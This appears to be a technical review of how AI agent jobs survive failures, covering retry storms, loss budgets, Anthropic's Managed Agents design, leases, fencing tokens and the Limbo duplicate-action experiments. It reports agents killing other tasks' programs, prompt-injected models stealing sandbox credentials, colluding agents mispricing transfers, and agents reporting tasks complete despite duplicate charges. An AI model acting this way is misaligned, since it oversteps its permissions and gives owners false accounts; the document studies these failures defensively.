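In a simulation of 48 hours of Copilot traffic, 97.4 per cent of jobs under Duru finished their model calls within five times their standalone time, compared with 93.4 per cent under Nvidia's Dynamo. Duru used an average of 76 GPUs, against Dynamo's 89. The tests used recorded sessions, so they cannot measure how users would respond, for example by starting more separate agents.

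### Retry storms

Retries saved most of the agents in the HiveMind tests, but they can also bring a service down. Suppose a service that normally handles 1,000 requests a minute slows to 500, and every failed request is retried a minute later. In the first minute, 500 requests fail. In the second, they return alongside 1,000 new ones, and 1,000 fail. By the third minute, the service receives 2,000 requests but can still handle only 500. Engineers call this a retry storm. According to Jarmak, it then spreads as queues grow, whole tasks time out, and their callers restart them from the beginning.

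A limit of three retries per request does not prevent this, since 1,000 failing requests may still produce 3,000 retries. Jarmak recommends a retry budget, which limits retries to a fraction of all traffic. With a budget of 10 per cent, 1,000 requests allow 100 retries. The waits between attempts should also be partly random, as they are in HiveMind, so that requests that failed at the same time are not all retried at once.

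Recovering from an outage involves more than repeating failed calls. Some jobs have lost their worker, and others have sent a charge without learning whether it went through. Resolving these jobs requires the same model service and reviewers as new work. Starting all the recovery work at once stalls new jobs and may make the service fail again, but always putting new jobs first leaves the charges unresolved. Jarmak therefore argues that recovery traffic needs its own limit, with some capacity reserved for each kind of work. HiveMind sends retries through the same gate as everything else, and Agyemang and colleagues mention no such reserve.

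How much to reserve is an open question. Jarmak gives no general figure but proposes an experiment that would cause an outage, release a known backlog, and compare unlimited with limited recovery on waiting times, recovery time and duplicated effects. The advice so far rests on experience with ordinary web services, though a retry storm adds load in the same way whoever sends the requests.

### Admitting jobs by the harm they could do

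A fleet of agents can stay within every limit on tokens and requests and still spend more than its owner can afford to lose. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of potential loss in a day. When a supplier's price jumps, all fifty agents decide to buy at once. Each order is within its own limit, but together the orders can exceed what the company can tolerate.

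One proposal is to budget potential loss much as an operating system budgets memory. Each action has a charge based on the loss that would remain after any refund or other recovery. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so the charge is its 95th percentile, which the real loss should exceed only one time in twenty. In the simulated company, this comes to 52 per cent of an order's value, so an order for $15,000 has a charge of $7,800. The budget has room for 32 such orders.

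Before an action goes ahead, the system checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, the workflow it belongs to and the company. If the charge fits all three, the system reserves it in all of them together. Otherwise it refuses the action or passes it to a person. A reservation becomes permanent when the action takes effect and lapses if the agent cancels the action. A separate pricing service sets the charge, because an agent under an attacker's influence could describe a non-refundable payment as refundable. An action of unknown type gets the highest charge that might apply.

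In 300 simulated runs with limits on individual orders only, the company exceeded its tolerance every time, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the budget, it never did. The paper also reports an overrun of 48 times with a thousand agents, but that increase comes from the larger fleet. The tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents and their total spending both grew twentyfold.

The budget let through only 14 per cent of the orders that followed the price jump, and then blocked ordinary orders until the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93 per cent of the later work, but added $75,000 of potential loss that someone had knowingly accepted.

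The system depends on correct charges. When the researchers halved the charges, 32 per cent of runs exceeded the tolerance. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, 77 per cent exceeded it. Even correct charges failed if the event that triggered the orders also made them harder to recover. When average recovery fell from 75 to 25 per cent, 59 per cent of runs went over the tolerance while the system's accounts still balanced. Real cases may be harder to price than purchases. For more than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Railway could not say whether the data was recoverable, so a cautious pricing service would have had to price the deletion as a total loss.

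Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also checked whether agents act in step, using 38,452 recorded runs from two public sets of agent tests. When many agents met the same planted instruction, an average of 84 per cent took the same outside action. This supports the worry about shared triggers, though it covers the agents' actions and not any resulting losses. The accounting is fast, at 2.6 millionths of a second per reservation, but that figure comes from one machine that kept everything in memory and would have lost its accounts in a crash. Nobody has yet tested the budget with working agents, real refunds or accounts spread over several machines.

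## Keeping a job alive when its worker fails: Anthropic's Managed Agents and leases

A job can still lose the computer it runs on after it gets past the scheduler. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running customers' long agent jobs, originally handled this badly. Each job, which Anthropic calls a session, ran in a single container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container held the harness, the record of the session and the files the model was working on.

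This was easy to build, since the harness could edit files directly and Anthropic didn't have to design connections between separate services. But when a container failed, Anthropic lost the whole session. An invoice job, for example, would have lost its only record of having sent the charge.

Some containers stopped responding without dying. Engineers could see only the container's event stream, in which a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container. Because the container often also held the customer's data, Anthropic could not in practice debug these failures.

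### A log, a harness and a sandbox

Anthropic then separated the session, the harness and the container. The session became a log stored outside the container, and the harness can add to this log but not rewrite it. The harness became a replaceable program, and the container became a sandbox used only for running code and editing files.

The harness writes to the log as it works. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the log includes every model call, tool call and result. If the harness crashes, the service starts another with the session's identifier, and the new harness fetches the log and continues from the last event. The log also helps in long sessions, which outgrow the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness then has to summarise or drop older material, but the originals stay in the log, and the harness can fetch the ones it needs, such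 as the events just before a particular action.

The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the container fails, the harness catches this and reports it to the model as a tool error. If the model tries again, the service can build a new container from a standard recipe.

However, the model would get that same error whether a script in the sandbox had never started or had sent an email just before the container died. Anthropic saves a container's state when the session goes idle, so a crash in the middle of work presumably also loses any file changes since the last save.

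The split also made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for its container before the model could begin, even if it never ran any code. With the split, the median time to the first output fell by roughly 60 per cent and the 95th percentile by over 90 per cent. These figures cover only the start of a response, and a session that needs a container may still have to wait for it later. Anthropic gives no figures for how many sessions recover from a crash, which would better measure whether the new design keeps jobs alive.

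### Credentials outside the sandbox

Code written by the model used to run in the same container as the session's credentials. An attacker who hid instructions in something the model read only had to get it to look at its own environment to steal those credentials. The attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

Anthropic now keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When the model calls an MCP tool, a proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential either. For code repositories, Anthropic originally described using an access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and configuring git so the model could send changes back without handling the token. It is unclear from that description whether a program in the sandbox could read the token from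 git's settings. By June 2026, Anthropic listed GitHub tokens among the credentials kept in the vault.

A vault protects only the credentials people store in it. The token that the PocketOS agent found was in an ordinary file, where an agent in a Managed Agents sandbox could have found it too. A misled model can also misuse a credential without seeing it, by using the proxy to make any call the credential allows.

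Customers who run the sandboxes on their own machines are responsible for part of this separation. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* advises them to keep their main API key off the machine that runs the tools, because the agent's tool calls could read it there.

### Replaying the log after a crash

Business software used the same basic technique long before agents. Programmers call it *durable execution*, and Temporal and Microsoft's Durable Functions are well-known systems for it. An engine runs an ordinary program and records the result of each step. After a crash, it runs the program again from the top, but returns the recorded results for finished steps. The invoice job might go as follows.

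1. The program asks the model what to do. The engine logs the model's output, a request to charge 180 euros for invoice 2291.
2. The program sends the charge, and the engine logs the receipt.
3. The worker crashes before writing the payment record.
4. Another worker starts the program from the top. The engine supplies the logged output and receipt without contacting the model or the payment service, and the program goes on to write the payment record.

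Replay works only if the program takes the same path as before, so it must reuse the logged values for clock readings, random numbers and model calls. A fresh model call might ask for the customer's address first, and the program would then answer it with the next result in the log, the receipt for a charge. Khan (2026) points out in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* that setting the model to always pick the most likely next token does not fully solve this, because the output can still vary.

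Managed Agents does not need to rerun a program in this way, since most of what a harness has to remember is the conversation.

Both designs are vulnerable between performing an effect and logging it. If the worker crashes after the charge but before recording the receipt, the next worker finds a request without a result. Like a harness that never got a reply, it cannot tell whether the charge went through. A transaction prevents this only when the effect is a change to the database that holds the log. For outside calls, durable execution can guarantee only that a *recorded* step will not run again. Engines usually repeat a step that has no recorded result, which is safe if the step is idempotent or carries an idempotency key. Anthropic does not describe what a new harness does when the log ends with an unanswered tool call.

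### How a lease works

A log lets another worker continue the job, but the system still has to establish that the old worker has gone. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed a way to do this, though its purpose was to let workstations keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a lease on a file could use its copy without checking with the server each time. If someone else wanted to change the file, the server waited until the leaseholder approved the change or the lease ran out. A crashed workstation could therefore delay others only until its lease ran out.

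For jobs, the procedure has four steps.

1. **Acquire.** A worker asks for the job. In one indivisible operation, the job database checks that nobody holds a current lease and records the worker's name, an expiry time and a new fencing token, one higher than the last.
2. **Renew.** The worker sends heartbeats, and each one moves the expiry time forward, provided the worker still holds the lease.
3. **Expire.** If the heartbeats stop, the lease runs out at its expiry time.
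4. **Take over.** Another worker acquires the lease with the next token, reads the log and continues.

Anthropic's *Work*, the reference for customers who run their own sandboxes, describes a lease of this kind. A worker takes a session from a queue and must acknowledge it, by default within five seconds, or another worker may reclaim the session. The worker's first heartbeat claims the lease. Each later heartbeat can include the time the server recorded for the previous one. If the times don't match, for example because another worker sent a heartbeat in between, the server returns an error. This lease covers the customer's tool worker, but Anthropic does not explain how it stops two of its own harnesses from continuing the same session at once.

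Leases depend on clocks. The two clocks need not show the same time, but they must run at nearly the same speed. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long the holder can safely rely on a lease as

t_c = t_s − d − ε,

where t_s is the length the server granted, d is the time the grant takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for clock error. (If the result is negative, the lease is worthless and t_c is zero.) With a 60-second lease, half a second for delivery and one second for clock error, a worker should stop relying on the lease after 58.5 seconds. A server clock that runs fast is dangerous, because the server may give the job away while the worker still trusts its lease. A slow server clock only delays the takeover. If the server itself crashes and forgets who held what, it can wait for the longest lease it might have granted before granting any more.

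### A worker that wakes up too late

Suppose worker A takes a 60-second lease on the invoice job and then pauses for 90 seconds. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes this failure and gives the token numbers used below.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | Worker A acquires the lease with token 33 |
| 5 s | A freezes just before writing the payment record |
| 60 s | The lease expires |
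| 62 s | Worker B acquires the lease with token 34 and reads the log |
| 70 s | B writes the payment record, and the database stores the number 34 |
| 95 s | A wakes up and sends its own write with token 33; the database rejects it because 33 is lower than 34 |

A resumes as if no time had passed. Having A check its lease just before writing would not help, because the pause can come between the check and the write. Some programming languages occasionally pause a program to free memory, and Kleppmann notes that such pauses have lasted minutes. Network delays can cause the same problem even if A never pauses. In an incident at GitHub, the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. With a delay like that, a request A sent before its lease expired could arrive afterward.

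The token works only if the database stores the highest token it has received and compares each write's token with it, in the same operation as the write. Even then, if A resumed between 62 and 70 seconds, the database would not yet have received token 34 and would accept A's write. Worker B can prevent this by registering its token with the database before it reads anything.

A public payment service doesn't check a company's fencing tokens. If A had frozen just before sending the charge, it would send it when it resumed, even if B had already charged the customer. Only an idempotency key shared by both workers would prevent the second charge. The company could check tokens in its own gateway, but a request that had already left the gateway might still arrive late.

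Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a method of locking with the database Redis, partly because it does not produce a number that rises with each lock. Redlock's inventor published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann conceded some points but kept his conclusion. The makers of etcd, another database used for locks, provide two small programs that reproduce the problem and the remedy. A lease without tokens is enough for some jobs. If two workers compile the same report, for example, the company only pays a little extra for computing.

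### How long should a lease last?

A short lease frees the job quickly after a crash but requires more frequent heartbeats. Gray and Cheriton found that even a short lease removes most of the checking traffic. With one workstation per file, a lease of effective length t_c reduces that traffic to 1/(1 + R × t_c) of what it would be without leases, where R is the number of reads per second. Their workstation made 0.864 reads per second, so a ten-second lease cut the traffic to about 10 per cent. Tripling the lease would cut it to about 4 per cent, but a crash could then block other users for three times as long. They recommended a lease of about ten seconds.

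Job workers face a similar choice, though the numbers differ. The table assumes 1,000 running jobs whose workers renew their leases after a third of the lease time has passed.

| Lease | Heartbeats per second, all jobs | Wait for a takeover after a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 seconds | 500 | 4 to 6 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 50 | 40 to 60 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 6 minutes 40 seconds to 10 minutes |

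The last column also shows roughly how long a healthy worker can pause without losing its job. With a 60-second lease, a worker that freezes just before a heartbeat is due loses the job after 40 seconds. A minute's delay after a crash hardly matters for an agent job lasting hours, so a lease of a minute or more seems sensible unless someone is waiting for the answer.

A harness may wait several minutes for one model response. It should send heartbeats from a separate part of the program, or other workers will treat it as failed. But those heartbeats may continue after the main part gets stuck, so the job also needs a limit on how long it can go without progress.

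### Waiting days for a person

A job waiting for a manager's answer should not hold a lease, because the manager may be away until Monday and no sensible lease lasts that long. The harness records the question and releases the job. When the answer arrives, the job returns to the queue, and any worker can take a new lease on it.

In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a session becomes idle when it needs a person's approval. The event that carries the person's answer contains "allow" or "deny" and the pending tool call's ID, so the harness can match the answer to the right request even if several are waiting.

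*Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of waiting with supercomputers instead of people. An agent submits a computation and goes inactive, while an ordinary program monitors the computation and wakes the agent when it finishes. In two trials, the agents stayed inactive for 37 and 84 minutes and made no calls to check progress. Checking every five minutes would have taken 8 and 17 calls. The monitoring program may deliver the same wake-up event twice, so each event has an identifier that lets the receiver discard repeats. The system does not guarantee that outside effects happen exactly once. Both waits were under an hour and a half, so they do not establish that a job can resume after a week, when passwords may have expired and the invoice may have changed.

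Protocols have been moving in the same direction. In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Vaswani explains, a client had to hold a connection open to receive a server's question and answer it. Since July 2026, the server has included the question in an ordinary status reply, and the client answers later in a separate request. MCP still allows a server to mark a task as failed and delete it once its time limit has passed. The limit in Vaswani's demonstration is five minutes, which is too short for an approval that may take all night.

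The states an operator sees depend on the protocol. Anthropic's *Session operations* lists four for Managed Agents. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists A2A's states, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* identifies four of them as final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected.

| Situation | MCP task | A2A task | Managed Agents session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted, not yet started | usually working | submitted | no separate status |
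| In progress | working | working | running |
| Retrying after a temporary fault | no separate status | no separate status | rescheduling |
| Waiting for a person | input required | input required | idle |
| Waiting for more login details | no separate status | auth required | no separate status |
| Finished | completed | completed | idle |
| Stopped by its owner | cancelled | canceled | idle |
| Failed for good | failed | failed | terminated |
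| Refused | no separate status | rejected | no separate status |

A2A's ninth state is "unspecified", for a task whose condition nobody knows. The A2A specification of May 2025 recommends "auth required" when an agent finds partway through a task that it needs credentials for another system. In Managed Agents, "idle" could mean that the invoice job has finished or that it has been waiting since Friday for a manager. The owner has to check the latest idle event in the log, which lists any tool calls awaiting an answer.

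### LeaseGuard: protecting a healthy owner

Agents can also interrupt each other's work when every worker is healthy. For example, if a new task needs a network port that another program is using, an agent with administrator rights can finish its task by killing that program.

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives running tasks leases on the resources they depend on. Before another task acts on a leased resource, ordinary software checks whether the task holding the lease is healthy and whether the action would harm it. If both are true, the software blocks the action unless an authorised operator has issued a one-time override. It can also suggest an alternative, such as another port, or limit how much memory the new task takes.

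The researchers tested this on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B, using 60 invented conflicts. The results below combine both models.

| Protection | Healthy owner displaced | New task done, owner unharmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5% | 10.8% |
| Instruction to preserve other tasks | 73.3% | 21.7% |
| Ban on destructive operations | 0% | 10.8% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |

A lock that made tasks take turns did no better than no protection, because an agent could still kill the other program when its own turn came. A blanket ban also achieves LeaseGuard's zero, but with LeaseGuard, agents still finished nearly all their tasks. They tried a suggested alternative in 81 cases and completed the task in 73 of them.

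Lease expiry was a weakness in LeaseGuard, which let another task destroy a healthy owner's work when the owner missed a renewal. A job can usually survive its worker losing a lease, because the log preserves its progress and another worker continues. But when an agent kills another agent's program, there may be nothing to take over, so Zhu and colleagues recommend reliable renewal or a health check before anyone reclaims the resource. An earlier version also let an agent impersonate the owner by giving the owner's task identifier. LeaseGuard cannot stop commands that bypass it, and the models in the test chose from a fixed list of operations, which is much easier to control than a free command line.

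### When two agents change the same record

Fencing tokens distinguish successive workers on one job, but they don't prevent conflicts between two jobs that hold valid leases and use the same data. Khan gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. During that time, the traveller changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June, even though nothing has crashed. Databases have handled such conflicts for decades, but their transactions usually last a fraction of a second, while a model may take minutes between reading and writing.

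Khan's example is invented, but a related fault occurred in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. One update silently overwrote another, and Khan reproduced the fault with the project's own test. It is unclear how often such faults happen. In three sets of sessions with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of cases, but Khan designed the tasks that gave the lowest and highest figures to produce extreme results.

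One remedy is to lock the data while the agent works. This raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alternatively, the harness can check before saving whether anything the agent read has changed. If so, it discards the output and calls the model again. The check increased token use by about 8 per cent on one set of tasks, with no detectable increase on the others, so it looks like the better default when conflicts are rare.

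The check has to cover agents that write nothing to the shared data. When Khan exempted them, 3 per cent of cases in one set of tasks still went wrong unnoticed. An agent that reads a date and books a flight with an outside airline can't overwrite anybody's work, but it can book the wrong day if the date changes before it books. For the invoice job, the harness should read the invoice again just before it sends the charge. This would catch a cancellation made while the model spends minutes preparing the request, though not one made in the instant between the second reading and the charge.

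## Retrying without acting twice: the Limbo experiments

A worker that takes over the invoice job may find a charge request in the log with no reply, and must decide whether to send the charge again. To prevent a second charge, the model could check first, the harness could control retries, or the payment service could recognise repeated requests. To find out which matters most, Li built Limbo, a simulated company in which agents' requests go wrong in controlled ways, and published the results in September 2026.

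### A company where replies go missing

Limbo simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent gets an office task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. One of its requests then meets one of twelve faults. Some faults are obvious, such as a service being down. Others leave the agent unable to tell what happened, such as a timeout that looks the same whether the request was lost, took effect without a reply or is still on its way. In another fault, the network delivers one request twice and the agent gets a normal success message.

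A ledger records every effect, and a program compares it with what the task required. An episode is an *exactly-once success* if every required effect happened once and still stands at the end, and the agent damaged nothing else. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one of the charges, Limbo counts the task as done but records a duplicate, because the customer did pay 360 euros and may have gone overdrawn before the refund arrived.

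Li ran nine models in a simple harness, and some of them also in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI), for a total of 25,930 episodes. Agents could read back what a service had recorded, wait, or ask a simulated operator who knew what had happened.

### Why checking first is not enough

The timeline below follows the invoice job through two situations in which the harness looks for the first charge before sending it again.

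| Time | The first request was lost | The first request is stuck in a queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The harness sends the charge | The harness sends the charge |
| 30 s | Timeout | Timeout |
| 35 s | The list shows no charge | The list shows no charge |
| 40 s | The harness sends the charge again, and the customer pays 180 euros | The harness sends the charge again, and the customer pays 180 euros |
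| 90 s | Nothing happens | The first request goes through, and the customer pays another 180 euros |

Waiting longer before checking would have helped here, but no rule of this kind works for every delay. Li's proof takes four steps.

1. Take any rule that decides when to retry using only what the harness can observe. Suppose that whenever the first request is lost, the rule gets the customer charged within ten minutes.
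2. A lost request never charges anyone, so the rule must send a second request at some moment in those ten minutes.
3. Now suppose that the first request isn't lost but will sit in a queue for an hour. During the first ten minutes, the harness observes exactly what it would have observed in the other case, namely a timeout and no charge on the list.
4. The rule therefore sends the second request at the same moment as before. When the hour is up, the first request goes through as well.

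More generally, if the rule finishes within a time T and the list of charges can be λ behind, any delay longer than T + λ produces a double charge. Using a better model doesn't prevent this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the rule makes its decision.

A known limit on the delay helps. Suppose the payment company guarantees that no request takes effect more than two minutes after the timeout, and that its list is never more than a minute behind. The harness can then wait three minutes, read the list and rely on it. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li. The harness can also hand the question to a person instead of retrying, at the risk that nobody charges the customer.

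In *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log*, Andreakis (2026) proved related results with software that checks every step of a proof. A program that recovers from a crash using only its own records must send some request twice or leave some request unsent. Reading the receiving service's complete records doesn't solve the problem if an old request could still arrive. Andreakis's remedy is for the receiving service to reject any request sent before the crash, much as a database rejects a request with an old fencing token. However, the service may then reject a delayed request that would have finished necessary work.

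### Why the same key is enough

Pat Helland argued in ACM Queue in 2012 that sending a request and receiving no answer leaves a program with less information than it had before. He concluded that any message may arrive more than once, so the receiver has to make repeats harmless. For example, repeating a request to withdraw a billion dollars could withdraw the money twice, but a request to process "withdrawal XYZ" if nobody has processed it yet can be repeated safely, because the name XYZ serves as an idempotency key.

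Li's second proof assumes that a service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The harness sends the charge and repeats it under the same key until it gets an answer, so the customer pays at least once. Because every copy carries the same key, the customer pays only once, and the copy in the queue doesn't charge them again when it arrives.

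The proof holds only if the service handles keys as the proof assumes. A key has no effect at a service that ignores it, and in *UndoBench* keys prevented duplicates only at the three test services that enforced them. Limbo's billing service copies the rules of the payment company Stripe, which are a practical example of these assumptions. The table follows Stripe's *Advanced error handling* and covers version 1 of its programming interface.

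| What the harness receives | What it knows | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | Nothing about the charge | Resend with the same key and the same details, within 24 hours |
| Error 409 because a request with this key is still running | The first request has not finished | Wait, then resend with the same key |
| Error 500 | The charge may or may not exist | Look up the charge before doing anything else |
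| An error because the details don't match the key | The retry differs from the original | Find out what happened to the original before using a new key |
| Still no result after 24 hours | Nothing, and the key may be gone | Stop retrying, look up the charge and, if necessary, ask Stripe |

The third row shows a problem with Li's rule of repeating until there is an answer. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 saves the first response and returns it for every repeat, even if it was an error. A harness could keep resending the charge and get the same error 500 each time. Version 2 instead tries to finish failed work when the harness retries.

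Language models easily make the mistake of rewriting a request while reusing its old key. Stripe protects against this by comparing the details, so if the model asks for 190 euros under the old key, Stripe refuses.

### How long a key lasts and who creates it

Stripe keeps a version 1 key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. Version 2 has a 30-day window, while the billing company Chargebee allows only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. A request with a deleted key counts as new. If the worker on the invoice job crashes on Friday evening and another takes over on Monday, resending the charge with the original key could charge the customer again. The log should include the time of the first attempt as well as the key, so that the new worker can check whether the key still prevents a second charge.

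Stripe's libraries can create keys and retry automatically, but these keys may be lost when the harness restarts. Stripe advises applications that retry across restarts to create and store the key themselves.

The key has to identify one intended action. A key made only from the customer and the amount would treat two genuine charges of 180 euros as one. Andreakis recommends deriving the key once from the action's permanent position in the company's records. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded time, which works if the harness calculates the key once and stores it. If the harness recalculates it for each attempt, a retry gets a new key when it falls into the next time interval or comes from a replacement agent with a different identity.

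### An idempotent write can still go wrong

Keys matter for idempotent writes, such as marking an invoice as paid, as well as for actions like charges. Suppose the harness sends a request to mark an invoice as paid, gets no reply, and tries again successfully. A colleague then refunds the customer and marks the invoice as refunded. If the harness's first request arrives now, it changes the invoice back to paid and overwrites the colleague's update.

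Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, reproduced such failures in real MCP tools in November. In one test, an agent marked a changed file to go into a program's next saved version, then removed the mark. A delayed copy of the first request restored the mark. Without protection, three of nine runs ended in the wrong state. A file-writing tool that its makers had labelled idempotent failed differently. It empties a file before filling it, so a delayed copy of a request could leave the file briefly empty after a retry had already succeeded.

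MCP lets a tool's maker declare that repeated calls are harmless, but the declaration doesn't account for changes other people make between the calls. An idempotency key with an enforced record would protect those changes, because the service would recognise the delayed request as finished work. A version number would also protect them, by letting the service refuse outdated writes. Without either, the harness can wait for the first call to finish, but waiting completed none of the nine tests in which the reply never came. Retrying regardless completed all nine and got three wrong. Li's program, which retried only when a late copy could do no damage, completed six correctly and reported the other three as uncertain. Li chose these few tests to bring out particular failures, so they don't show how common those failures are.

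### How often models acted twice

Limbo tested nine models, six of which Li calls frontier models. When a timed-out request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, these six duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of episodes. They nearly always checked the service's records first and found the effect there. The duplication rate was 8 per cent when the service returned an error 500 although the request had succeeded, 56 per cent when the request was still on its way, and 74 per cent when the network delivered it twice.

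The table shows the share of each model's episodes that contained a duplicate. The first results column combines lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches, all of which an immediate check can resolve.

| Model | A check can resolve it | Still on its way | Delivered twice | Exactly-once success, all faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
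| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

(GPT-4.1 completed only 87 per cent of its episodes.)

The models differ widely in the first column but very little in the third. An agent whose request arrives twice gets a success message and has no reason to do anything, so only a key sent with the original request could have prevented the duplicate. GPT-6 Astra's 25 per cent for late commits is the best in its column. In one published episode, it asked the operator about a post that had timed out instead of posting again. The plausible ranges for late commits overlap, at 13 to 42 per cent for Astra and 30 to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, so Astra's lead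 could be due to chance.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested some newer models on the easier kind of fault. A service returned an error 500 that did not show whether the request had taken effect, but nothing arrived late, so the model could find out by checking. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6 per cent of its tasks without the fault and 96.2 per cent with it, and GPT-6 Astra stayed at 91 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.5 to 79.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 92.4 to 76.7 per cent. The best models seem to have learned to check before retrying, although Fable and Astra attempted each task only once.

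Being able to check whether a write succeeded can even make duplicates more likely. Frontier models in Limbo duplicated 28 to 31 per cent of unprotected writes when they could read back the result, because they trusted an empty list to mean that the write hadn't happened. When they couldn't check, they asked the operator in 87 per cent of cases and duplicated only 13 per cent of writes.

Even agents that waited before retrying often didn't wait long enough. Limbo's search of sent emails can be two minutes behind. Suppose a request to send an email times out after 30 seconds, but the email goes out at 90 seconds and appears in the search at 210. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout searches at 150 seconds, finds nothing and sends the email again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request produced a duplicate.

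Li's instructions ended with a request to perform each action exactly once. Without that request, the rate of duplicate actions after faults that a check could resolve rose from 4 to 7 per cent for the frontier models tested and from 29 to 51 per cent for the weaker ones. Few people giving an agent a real task would think to include the request, so the results in the table are probably better than agents would achieve in practice.

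### What happened when every service accepted keys

Only two of Limbo's eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accepted an idempotency key in the main experiment. Li then changed the services so that all eleven did. Four models with no other help duplicated 4 per cent of writes after the change, down from 28 per cent. The rate fell from 61 to 9 per cent for late requests and from 74 to 7 per cent for requests delivered twice.

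The agents attached keys in 98 per cent of episodes without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from keys they had left out or changed. Agents resent a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68 per cent of these led to a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. A harness could avoid both mistakes by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt, whatever key the model supplies. Li suggests this but did not test it.

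Li added this experiment after seeing the first results, so it is exploratory, but the difference is large and the second proof explains it.

### Automatic retries, other harnesses and longer waits

Many software libraries retry failed requests automatically, up to three times in Li's version. HiveMind could safely retry calls to a model this way, but for requests that change something, automatic retrying was the worst method Li tested. Exactly-once success fell from 72 to 50 per cent because the library had already repeated the request before any error reached the model. Stripe's libraries avoid repeating the action by sending the same key with each automatic retry.

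The choice of harness made almost no difference to the rate of duplicates, which occurred in 26 per cent of episodes with the simple harness and 27 to 30 per cent with the three production harnesses. Token use differed more, with Codex CLI using about 153,000 tokens per episode against 12,000 for the simple harness. Li gave all the harnesses the same instructions and restricted them to Limbo's tools, which removes some of the differences between them in real use.

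Li also wrote a guard that sits between the model and the services. It checks before each retry, attaches keys where services accept them, and blocks repeats of actions it can't verify. The guard raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59 to 76 per cent but did little for the stronger models, and it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates from 50 to 71 per cent. After the guard told Sol that it would check before any retry, Sol asked the operator about late requests in 3 per cent of episodes, down from 12, but the guard couldn't detect requests still in transit either.

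If a service has no keys, the remaining option is to wait. Li had the harness hold back each retry for a set time and then check. In one test, every late request took effect after 90 seconds, and in the other, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. The times are simulated minutes per episode.

| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Time | Success, varying delay | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
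| The agent decides | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes before retrying worked better than using keys, because agents sometimes forgot their keys. Waiting is a good, simple solution for a service that guarantees a short limit on delays. When delays varied, even waiting an hour wasn't enough. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, and nobody has measured how long real payment or email requests stay in transit.

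Li gave one version of the harness complete information about every request still on its way, but it reached only 87 per cent across all faults. Nearly all its remaining duplicates came from requests delivered twice to services without keys.

### Agents rarely notice what they have done

In 1,279 episodes of the main experiment, the agent caused at least one duplicate. In 90 per cent of these it reported the task as completed, and in 80 per cent it also listed nothing as uncertain. An owner who read only the final report would have had no reason to look for a second charge. The harness should therefore compare its log of requests with the payment service's list of charges, and repeat the check later, because a late charge may not appear until after the agent finishes.

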